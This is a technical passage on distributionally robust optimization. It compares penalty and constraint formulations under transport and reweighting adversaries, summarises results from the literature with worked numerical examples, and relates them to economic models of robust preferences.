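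Gao's radius is a distance that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so ρ, which is in units of squared distance, shrinks like $1/n$. At small radii the matching penalty γ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, so a penalty used for the same purpose should grow like $\sqrt{n}$.

These rates do not determine the constant, and Gao notes that users often choose the radius by cross-validation. They train at several radii and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. This is a sound test if new data will resemble the old. If the model must withstand a shift, validating on held-out data from the original source will tend to select a radius that is too small, because those data contain none of the cases that robustness is meant to help with. The validation set then has to include shifted or attacked data, scored by the measure that matters in use, such as accuracy.

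Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, try to make training less sensitive to the choice of radius. Their objective gives weight β to the worst-case loss and 1 − β to the ordinary loss, which makes a large ball less conservative. Under the gradient approximation for small radii, the added term is proportional to the distance radius √ρ, so a weight of β has the same effect as multiplying that radius by β. The user then has to set two parameters when one would be enough. At larger radii, the weighted objective can behave differently from the worst-case loss over any single ball.

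### Choosing a penalty

A user can choose γ by validation in the same way, using a logarithmically spaced grid. The chosen value transfers poorly because a suitable γ depends on the scale of the loss and the smoothness of the trained model.

In practice, the inner problem limits how small the penalty γ can be. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ in their MNIST experiment, the share of images at which the inner problem was not strongly concave rose from 2% to more than 10%. They also trained networks over a range of penalties and attacked all of them at one fixed penalty. Lowering the training penalty brought diminishing gains in robustness. Networks trained with a higher penalty than the attack's, and so against a weaker adversary, lost accuracy gradually. This suggests that stopping at the smallest γ for which the inner search is still reliable sacrifices little robustness, though MNIST is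 an easy task.

To reach a target radius, users usually train a model, measure the achieved radius, and lower γ if the radius is too small or raise γ if it is too large. This can fail because each new γ can produce a different model, as regression models A and B showed. The radius may then jump in the wrong direction, or the search may stop at the worse of two models. Users also have to measure the radius again on the final network.

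### Setting an acceptable loss

Users who can name neither a radius nor a penalty may still know how much loss they can accept. Long, Sim and Zhou start from this in *Robust Satisficing* (2023). The user sets a target τ, somewhat above the lowest loss that ordinary training can reach, and the method looks for the model and the smallest γ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\ \le\ \tau+\gamma\,W_c(P,\hat P_n)\qquad\text{for every distribution } P$$

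When the distribution shifts, the loss can exceed the target by at most γ per unit of transport cost. This bound applies to every distribution, and the user does not have to set a radius.

Subtracting the transport term from both sides shows that the condition holds for every $P$ exactly when the highest penalised loss, $S_\theta(\gamma)$, is at most τ. Robust satisficing therefore minimises $\gamma$ subject to this bound, whereas the penalty formulation minimises $S_\theta(\gamma)$ for a fixed $\gamma$. The smallest values of $\gamma$ for regression models A and B are as follows.

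| Acceptable loss τ | Smallest γ for A | Smallest γ for B | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | 10.67 | B |
| 1.1 | 11.00 | 7.33 | B |
| 1.2 | 6.00 | 6.86 | A |

A target of 0.8 rules out A, whose loss is already 1 on unaltered data. At a target of 1.2, the method selects A because its loss, though higher on unaltered data, grows more slowly as the data are altered. A's loss at any distance $w$ from the sample is at most 1.2 + 6$w$.

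Searching for a γ that meets the target is also easier than searching for a radius. The best penalised value that any model can reach never rises as γ increases, even if the models are neural networks, because each model's own value never rises. If training solved each penalised problem exactly, a user could train at one γ, compare the average surrogate with τ, and move γ up or down without the reversals that can occur in a search for a radius. Real training only approximates this, and the choice of τ affects how well. A large τ leads to a small γ, which may lie in the range where gradient ascent misses the worst points. The computed surrogate is then too low, and the search can stop at a γ for which the intended bound does not hold.

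## Penalties and constraints when the adversary reweights data

In another branch of Duchi's work on DRO, the adversary reweights the examples instead of moving them. An f-divergence measures the size of the shift, and the user again chooses between a cap ρ and a penalty γ. Each example $i$ has a weight $w_i \ge 0$, and the weights average 1 over the sample. The f-divergence from the original sample is the average of $f(w_i)$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(w)=w\log w$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. Some papers omit the one-half, which doubles every chi-squared radius.

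### Which shifts reweighting can represent

Suppose a tenth of the patients in a training set belong to a minority group. If their share doubles to 20%, each minority patient has weight 2, each other patient has weight 0.89, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.056. If every future patient belongs to the minority, the weights are 10 and 0 and the divergence is 4.5. A chi-squared ball of radius 4.5 therefore covers a shift to any group that makes up at least a tenth of the sample, even if the user doesn't know which group it is. Reweighting also covers changes in how common a disease is, while the transport cost with fixed labels rules out such changes at every radius.

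Reweighting cannot represent a perturbed input. In the three-point example, the thresholds at 1.1 and 2.5 both classify every training point correctly, so both have zero loss under any reweighting. A reweighting adversary therefore gives no reason to prefer 2.5, although a small drift in the sensor would cause the threshold at 1.1 to misclassify inputs.

### The formulas for a penalty and a constraint

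With a KL penalty, the adversary maximises the weighted average loss minus γ times the average of $w_i\log w_i$. Extra weight on example $i$ changes this objective at a rate of $\ell_i-\gamma(\log w_i+1)$. Because the weights must average 1, the adversary can only shift weight between examples, and it stops when the rates are equal. The weights are then proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\gamma)$, and substituting them back gives the penalised value

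$$S_\theta(\gamma)=\gamma\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}\left[e^{\ell(\theta;Z)/\gamma}\right]$$

For a constraint, duality works as it did for transport. The worst-case loss is

$$V_\theta(\rho)=\inf_{\gamma>0}\left\{\gamma\rho+\gamma\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}\left[e^{\ell(\theta;Z)/\gamma}\right]\right\}$$

With the chi-squared divergence, the same argument gives weights of $1+(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/\gamma$, where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss. As long as none of these is negative,

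$$S_\theta(\gamma)=\bar\ell+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{2\gamma},\qquad V_\theta(\rho)=\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)},\qquad \gamma^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{2\rho}}$$

The reweighting adversary's added terms depend on how much the loss varies between examples, whereas the transport adversary's terms depend on how steeply the loss changes with the features.

Suppose two equally common examples have losses of 1 and 3, so the mean loss is 2 and the variance is 1. In the table, each expected loss after reweighting is also the value of the constrained problem at the radius in the next column.

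| Penalty | Weights | Expected loss | Radius | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, γ = 5 | 0.80 and 1.20 | 2.20 | 0.020 | 2.10 |
| KL, γ = 5 | 0.80 and 1.20 | 2.20 | 0.020 | 2.10 |
| Chi-squared, γ = 1 | 0 and 2 | 3.00 | 0.500 | 2.50 |
| KL, γ = 1 | 0.24 and 1.76 | 2.76 | 0.328 | 2.43 |

At γ = 5 the two divergences agree to the precision shown, because both functions $f$ have the same curvature at a weight of 1. At γ = 1 the chi-squared adversary reduces the easy example's weight to zero, which the KL adversary never does. Below γ = 1, the chi-squared variance formula overstates the penalised value because the adversary can't lower a weight below zero. At γ = 0.5, for example, the formula gives 3, but the true value is 2.75.

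Birrell and Shen analyse an adversary who can both reweight examples and move them. With the KL divergence, the constrained value is

$$\inf_{\gamma>0}\left\{\gamma\rho+\gamma\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}\left[e^{\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)/\gamma}\right]\right\}$$

The only change is that the robust surrogate $\phi_\gamma$ replaces the loss. Training first finds the worst perturbation of each example, then gives more weight to the examples whose perturbed versions do the most damage. The same $\gamma$ sets the penalty in both steps. The paper cites experiments in which the extra reweighting improved adversarial robustness, and its own contribution is a statistical guarantee for classification.

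### Small balls for confidence bounds

A user who expects no shift may still want to know how far the sample loss could be from the population loss. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, use f-divergence balls to build confidence intervals for the lowest population loss that any permitted model can reach. The upper end is the smallest worst-case loss over the ball, and the lower end is the smallest loss under the most favourable distribution in the ball.

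For this purpose the ball has to shrink. In the one-half convention, their radius is $q/(2n)$, where $q$ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Substituting it into the variance formula gives a worst-case loss of approximately

$$\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{q\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $q$ is 3.84, so the added term is 1.96 standard errors, as in the textbook interval for a mean. With 1,000 examples and a variance of 1, the radius is 0.0019, the added term is 0.062 and the matching penalty is about 16. If the radius were fixed, the interval would stay wide however much data arrived.

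Duchi and colleagues prove that the interval's coverage tends to exactly 95% when the population has a single best model and the losses meet regularity conditions, including finite variance. An upper bound alone needs only a smaller quantile, 2.71. They tested the intervals on simulated problems with known answers, repeating each experiment 1,250 times. The table compares how often their interval and one based on the normal distribution contained the true value.

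| Problem and sample size | Robust interval | Normal interval |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, n = 20 | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Portfolio, n = 1,000 | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Newsvendor, n = 20 | 30.1% | 91.4% |
| Newsvendor, n = 1,000 | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| Tail loss with heavy-tailed data, n = 1,000 | 53.1% | 98.5% |
| Tail loss with heavy-tailed data, n = 100,000 | 94.2% | 94.3% |

At small sample sizes, the robust intervals miss the true value far too often. One likely reason is that the adversary can only reweight losses already in the sample, so it cannot represent a rare, very large loss that the sample lacks. The theory gives the right radius for large samples, but when losses are heavy-tailed, this can require 100,000 examples.

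The same expansion shows that training on a small ball approximately penalises the variance of the loss. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation directly to the average loss has two drawbacks. The resulting objective is usually non-convex even when the loss is convex, and it can favour a model that is worse on some examples and better on none. Suppose one model has losses of 0 and 10 on two equally common examples and another has a loss of 10 on both. With ρ = 1, the penalised loss is 12.1 for the first model and 10 for the second. The worst-case loss is 10 for both, because the adversary can at most put all the weight on the harder example. The worst-case objective also stays convex when the loss is convex.

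In *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, Duchi and Namkoong (2016) develop this substitute for a variance penalty. They prove that it sometimes converges faster than ordinary training and report better test performance on several classification problems.

### Fixed balls for neglected groups

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, want to withstand a real change in the population, so they keep the radius fixed. At a fixed radius, the chi-squared adversary may give the easiest examples zero weight, and the worst-case loss becomes

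$$V_\theta(\rho)=\inf_{\eta}\left\{\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}\left[\max(0,\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta)^2\right]}+\eta\right\}$$

Only losses above the threshold η contribute to the expectation, so training concentrates on the hardest examples. A related objective, conditional value at risk, caps every weight at $1/\alpha$ and equals the average loss over the fraction α of the population with the highest loss.

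One of their examples shows how this can protect an unlabelled group. The data come from several groups with different means, and the model predicts a single number with squared-error loss. Suppose 90% of the data centre on 0 and 10% on 10. Ordinary training returns 1, the overall mean. As α falls towards zero, the robust solution approaches 5, which minimises the larger of the two groups' losses. But the squared distance from the prediction to the majority's mean rises from 1 to 25, so a very large ball makes the predictions much worse for the majority.

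A large ball also makes estimation harder, because the worst-case loss depends on rare, high losses. Duchi and Namkoong study divergences that grow like $w^k$ for large weights $w$, so a smaller $k$ allows more extreme weights. With $n$ training examples and $k$ of 2 or more, which includes chi-squared, the trained model's excess worst-case loss shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $k = 1.5$ it shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data rather than four times. They prove that, in general, no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

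One simulation trained linear classifiers on 100 examples with five features at ρ = 0.5, then rotated the rule that assigns labels. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss without a rotation, and the most robust setting, $k$ = 1.5, had the lowest after a large one. The direction of rotation was random, so the training data could not have revealed the new rule. The robust model probably had lower loss because its mistakes were less confident, and the hinge loss is smaller for such mistakes. In a regression problem where one feature had a different effect on 5% of examples, more robustness lowered the 90th percentile of the loss and slightly raised the average.

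They also propose ways to choose ρ and $k$ without data from the future population. One is to sort the training examples by outcome, split them into five groups and hold out a fifth of each. The user trains at several settings and keeps the model with the lowest loss on its worst held-out group. If a small sample from a group with worse-than-average results is available, the user can tune on that instead. In their simulations, both rules gave good results on the worst group but moderately worsened the average result. Neither rule guarantees protection against shifts outside the chosen ball.

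### Why the penalty is easier to train at scale

A fixed penalty lets an adversary that transports data treat each example separately. An adversary that reweights data can't do this, because the weights must average 1, so each weight depends on all the losses. Finding the exact weights requires evaluating the whole training set at every step. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) instead find the worst weights within a random batch and take a gradient step with those.

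This shortcut underestimates the robust objective. In the earlier example with losses of 1 and 3, half of all random batches of two contain one example of each kind. The rest contain two equal losses, so reweighting them cannot raise the average. With a chi-squared penalty of γ = 5, the average batch value is 2.05, while the true value is 2.10. With the matching constraint, ρ = 0.02, the average batch value is 2.10 and the true value is 2.20. For bounded losses, Levy and colleagues prove that the error under the penalty shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is now the batch size. Their bound under the constraint is of order $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$, which they show is close to the best possible without further assumptions.

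The constraint also makes the gradients noisier. Suppose the two losses are 1 and 1.001. The penalised adversary at γ = 5 uses weights of 0.9999 and 1.0001, because reweighting barely increases the loss. The constrained adversary still shifts the weights as far as the constraint allows, to 0.8 and 1.2. If a small change in the model reverses the order of the losses, these weights swap and the gradient jumps. Levy and colleagues prove that larger batches always reduce the gradient's variance under the penalty, but construct problems where larger batches do not reduce it under the constraint.

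Their theoretical results give the number of gradients of individual examples a method needs to come within ε of the lowest robust loss. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and $N$ is the size of the training set.

| | Chi-squared constraint | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Using all the data at every step | $N/\varepsilon^2$ | $N/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Best method of Levy and colleagues | $\rho/\varepsilon^3$ | $1/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ |
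| Lower limit for any method | $\rho/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ |

Neither method requires more computation as the training set or the number of parameters grows. The penalty result matches its lower bound, but the best rate for the constraint is still unknown.

Multilevel Monte Carlo achieves the penalty rate by estimating the gradient on a large batch with much less computation on average. Each step computes the gradient on a small batch, then draws a second batch of random size. The possible sizes double, and each is half as likely as the one before. The step then takes the gradient on the second batch, subtracts the average of the gradients on its two halves, and divides the difference by the probability of drawing that size. Adding the result to the small-batch gradient gives an estimate whose expected value equals that of the gradient on the largest permitted batch.

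To handle the constraint, the method adds γρ to the penalised objective and trains γ together with the model. A small γ makes the gradients noisy, so the method splits the range of γ into intervals whose upper end is twice the lower end, trains once in each, and keeps the run with the lowest estimated objective. With losses between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, this takes about seven runs. The smallest values of γ that matter are near ε/ρ, and substituting that value into the penalty's complexity of $1/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ gives the constraint's complexity of $\rho/\varepsilon^3$.

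Levy and colleagues tested the methods by training linear classifiers on features from pre-trained networks. One task mixed 60,000 handwritten MNIST digits with 600 typed ones, and the other used ImageNet. Batches of 50 to 5,000 came within 2% of the best objective with 9 to 16 times less work than full-batch training on digits, and 27 to 36 times less on ImageNet. For the chi-squared penalty on ImageNet, training took 16.5 minutes with batches of 5,000 and 380 minutes with the full training set. The error from small batches was usually negligible at sizes above 10, though the constraint on the digits task was an exception. Multilevel Monte Carlo, the better method in theory, was too noisy to reach the 2% target in the timed runs.

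On digits, robust training lowered the loss on the worst group by 17.5% to 27% compared with ordinary training, with little effect on the average. On ImageNet, it lowered the loss on the ten worst classes by 5% to 10% and raised their accuracy by about 4 points, but average accuracy fell by about 1 point and average loss rose by up to 10%. These results support reweighting in general more than either the penalty or the constraint formulation. Levy and colleagues advise tuning the penalty directly on validation data, because users seldom know ρ in advance.

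The gains were mostly in the loss and less in accuracy, which the case of a 0-1 loss helps explain. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and a model makes mistakes on a share $p$ of the data, the KL-penalised value is $\gamma\log(1-p+p\,e^{1/\gamma})$. This rises with $p$, so it ranks models as their error rates do. Reweighting can therefore change the choice of model only when the loss takes more than two values.

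### Neural networks and preference data

The results in the table assume a convex loss, but the bounds on batch error and gradient variance do not, and Levy and colleagues note that their algorithms run unchanged on neural networks. Another advantage of the penalty for neural networks is that the chi-squared penalised objective is smooth whenever the loss is smooth in the parameters, because the adversary's worst-case weights change gradually with the model. The constrained objective can still be non-differentiable wherever all the losses are equal.

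*Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyses the penalised problem for smooth non-convex losses. Its method, which uses normalised gradient steps and momentum, needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ gradients to find a point where the objective's gradient has length at most $\varepsilon$, the same order as in Sinha and colleagues' theorem for the Wasserstein penalty.

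In preference training for language models, reweighting can increase the influence of wrong labels. The data are pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. A common loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the model's score for the marked answer minus its score for the other. Suppose 10% of the pairs are marked wrongly and the model scores the better answer higher by 2 in every pair. The loss is 0.13 on correctly marked pairs and 2.13 on wrongly marked ones. A KL penalty with γ = 1 raises the wrongly marked pairs' share of the weight from 10% to 45%, and one with γ = 5 raises it to 14%.

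As the model becomes more confident, the penalty shifts more weight onto the wrongly labelled pairs, while the constraint holds their share steady. If the margin grows from 2 to 4, the penalty with γ = 1 raises their share from 45% to 86%. A constraint with a radius of about 0.41, which gives the same weights as the penalty at a margin of 2, keeps the share at 45% because the radius limits how much the weights can change, however large the losses become. Neither formulation distinguishes a mistaken annotator from a minority with different tastes, whose pairs would also have high losses and might deserve the extra weight.

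### Multiplier and constraint preferences in economics

Engineers and economists faced the same choice between a penalty and a constraint before machine learning researchers did. Duchi and Namkoong trace the constraint in control theory to Petersen and colleagues, who designed controllers for the worst dynamics within a KL ball. The exponential average that results from a KL penalty also appears in control theory, in David Jacobson's 1973 work on systems with exponential costs.

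In *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001), the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent study decision-makers who fear that their model of the economy is wrong. They distinguish a constraint problem, which caps the KL divergence of the true model from the assumed one, from a multiplier problem, which penalises that divergence. The multiplier is the penalty γ. In a problem that runs over many periods, a single cap requires the decision-maker to track how much of the allowed divergence remains, while a constant multiplier applies in every period. This makes the multiplier problem easier to solve step by step.

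As with the choice of a model in training, the penalty and constraint problems select the same option from a given set when γ matches ρ at the constrained optimum and that optimum is unique under both. But a preference ranks all possible options, including those outside the set, and the two problems give different rankings.

For example, a decision-maker might have to choose between the gamble with losses of 1 and 3 and a certain loss of 2.15. Under the chi-squared formulas, the gamble has a penalised value of 2.10 at γ = 5, so a decision-maker using the penalty accepts it. At ρ = 0.02, the radius that matches γ = 5 for this gamble, its worst-case loss is 2.20, so a decision-maker using the constraint takes the certain loss. The certain loss has a different matching penalty, γ = 0, because a larger budget cannot change it.

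Suppose both options also carry an independent loss that averages zero, has a variance of 3 and takes two equally likely values. Under the constraint, the gamble's value becomes 2.40 and the other option's becomes 2.50. The choice reverses because the adversary must now divide its budget between two sources of risk and can do less extra damage through the gamble. Under the penalty, the values are 2.40 and 2.45, so the gamble is still the better option. With a KL penalty, an independent loss adds exactly the same amount to the value of every option, so it doesn't change their ranking.

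Doubling every loss in the original choice has the opposite effect. The gamble's value becomes 4.40 under both formulations and the certain loss becomes 4.30, so the decision-maker with the constraint still takes the certain loss, but the one with the penalty switches to it. An investor whose preferences should not depend on the size of the stakes therefore has a reason to use a constraint, and one who wants to evaluate unrelated risks separately has a reason to use a KL penalty.

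Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity Aversion, Robustness, and the Variational Representation of Preferences*, place both in a wider class. Written in terms of losses, a decision-maker with variational preferences evaluates an option by

$$\sup_P\left\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-C(P)\right\}$$

where $C(P)$ is a convex cost of considering the distribution $P$. The constraint sets this cost to zero inside the ball and infinity outside it, while the multiplier sets it to γ times the KL divergence. Other costs lie between these, such as one that charges for divergence up to a limit and forbids anything beyond it. Levy and colleagues' general objective has this form, with a cap and a penalty acting on the same adversary.
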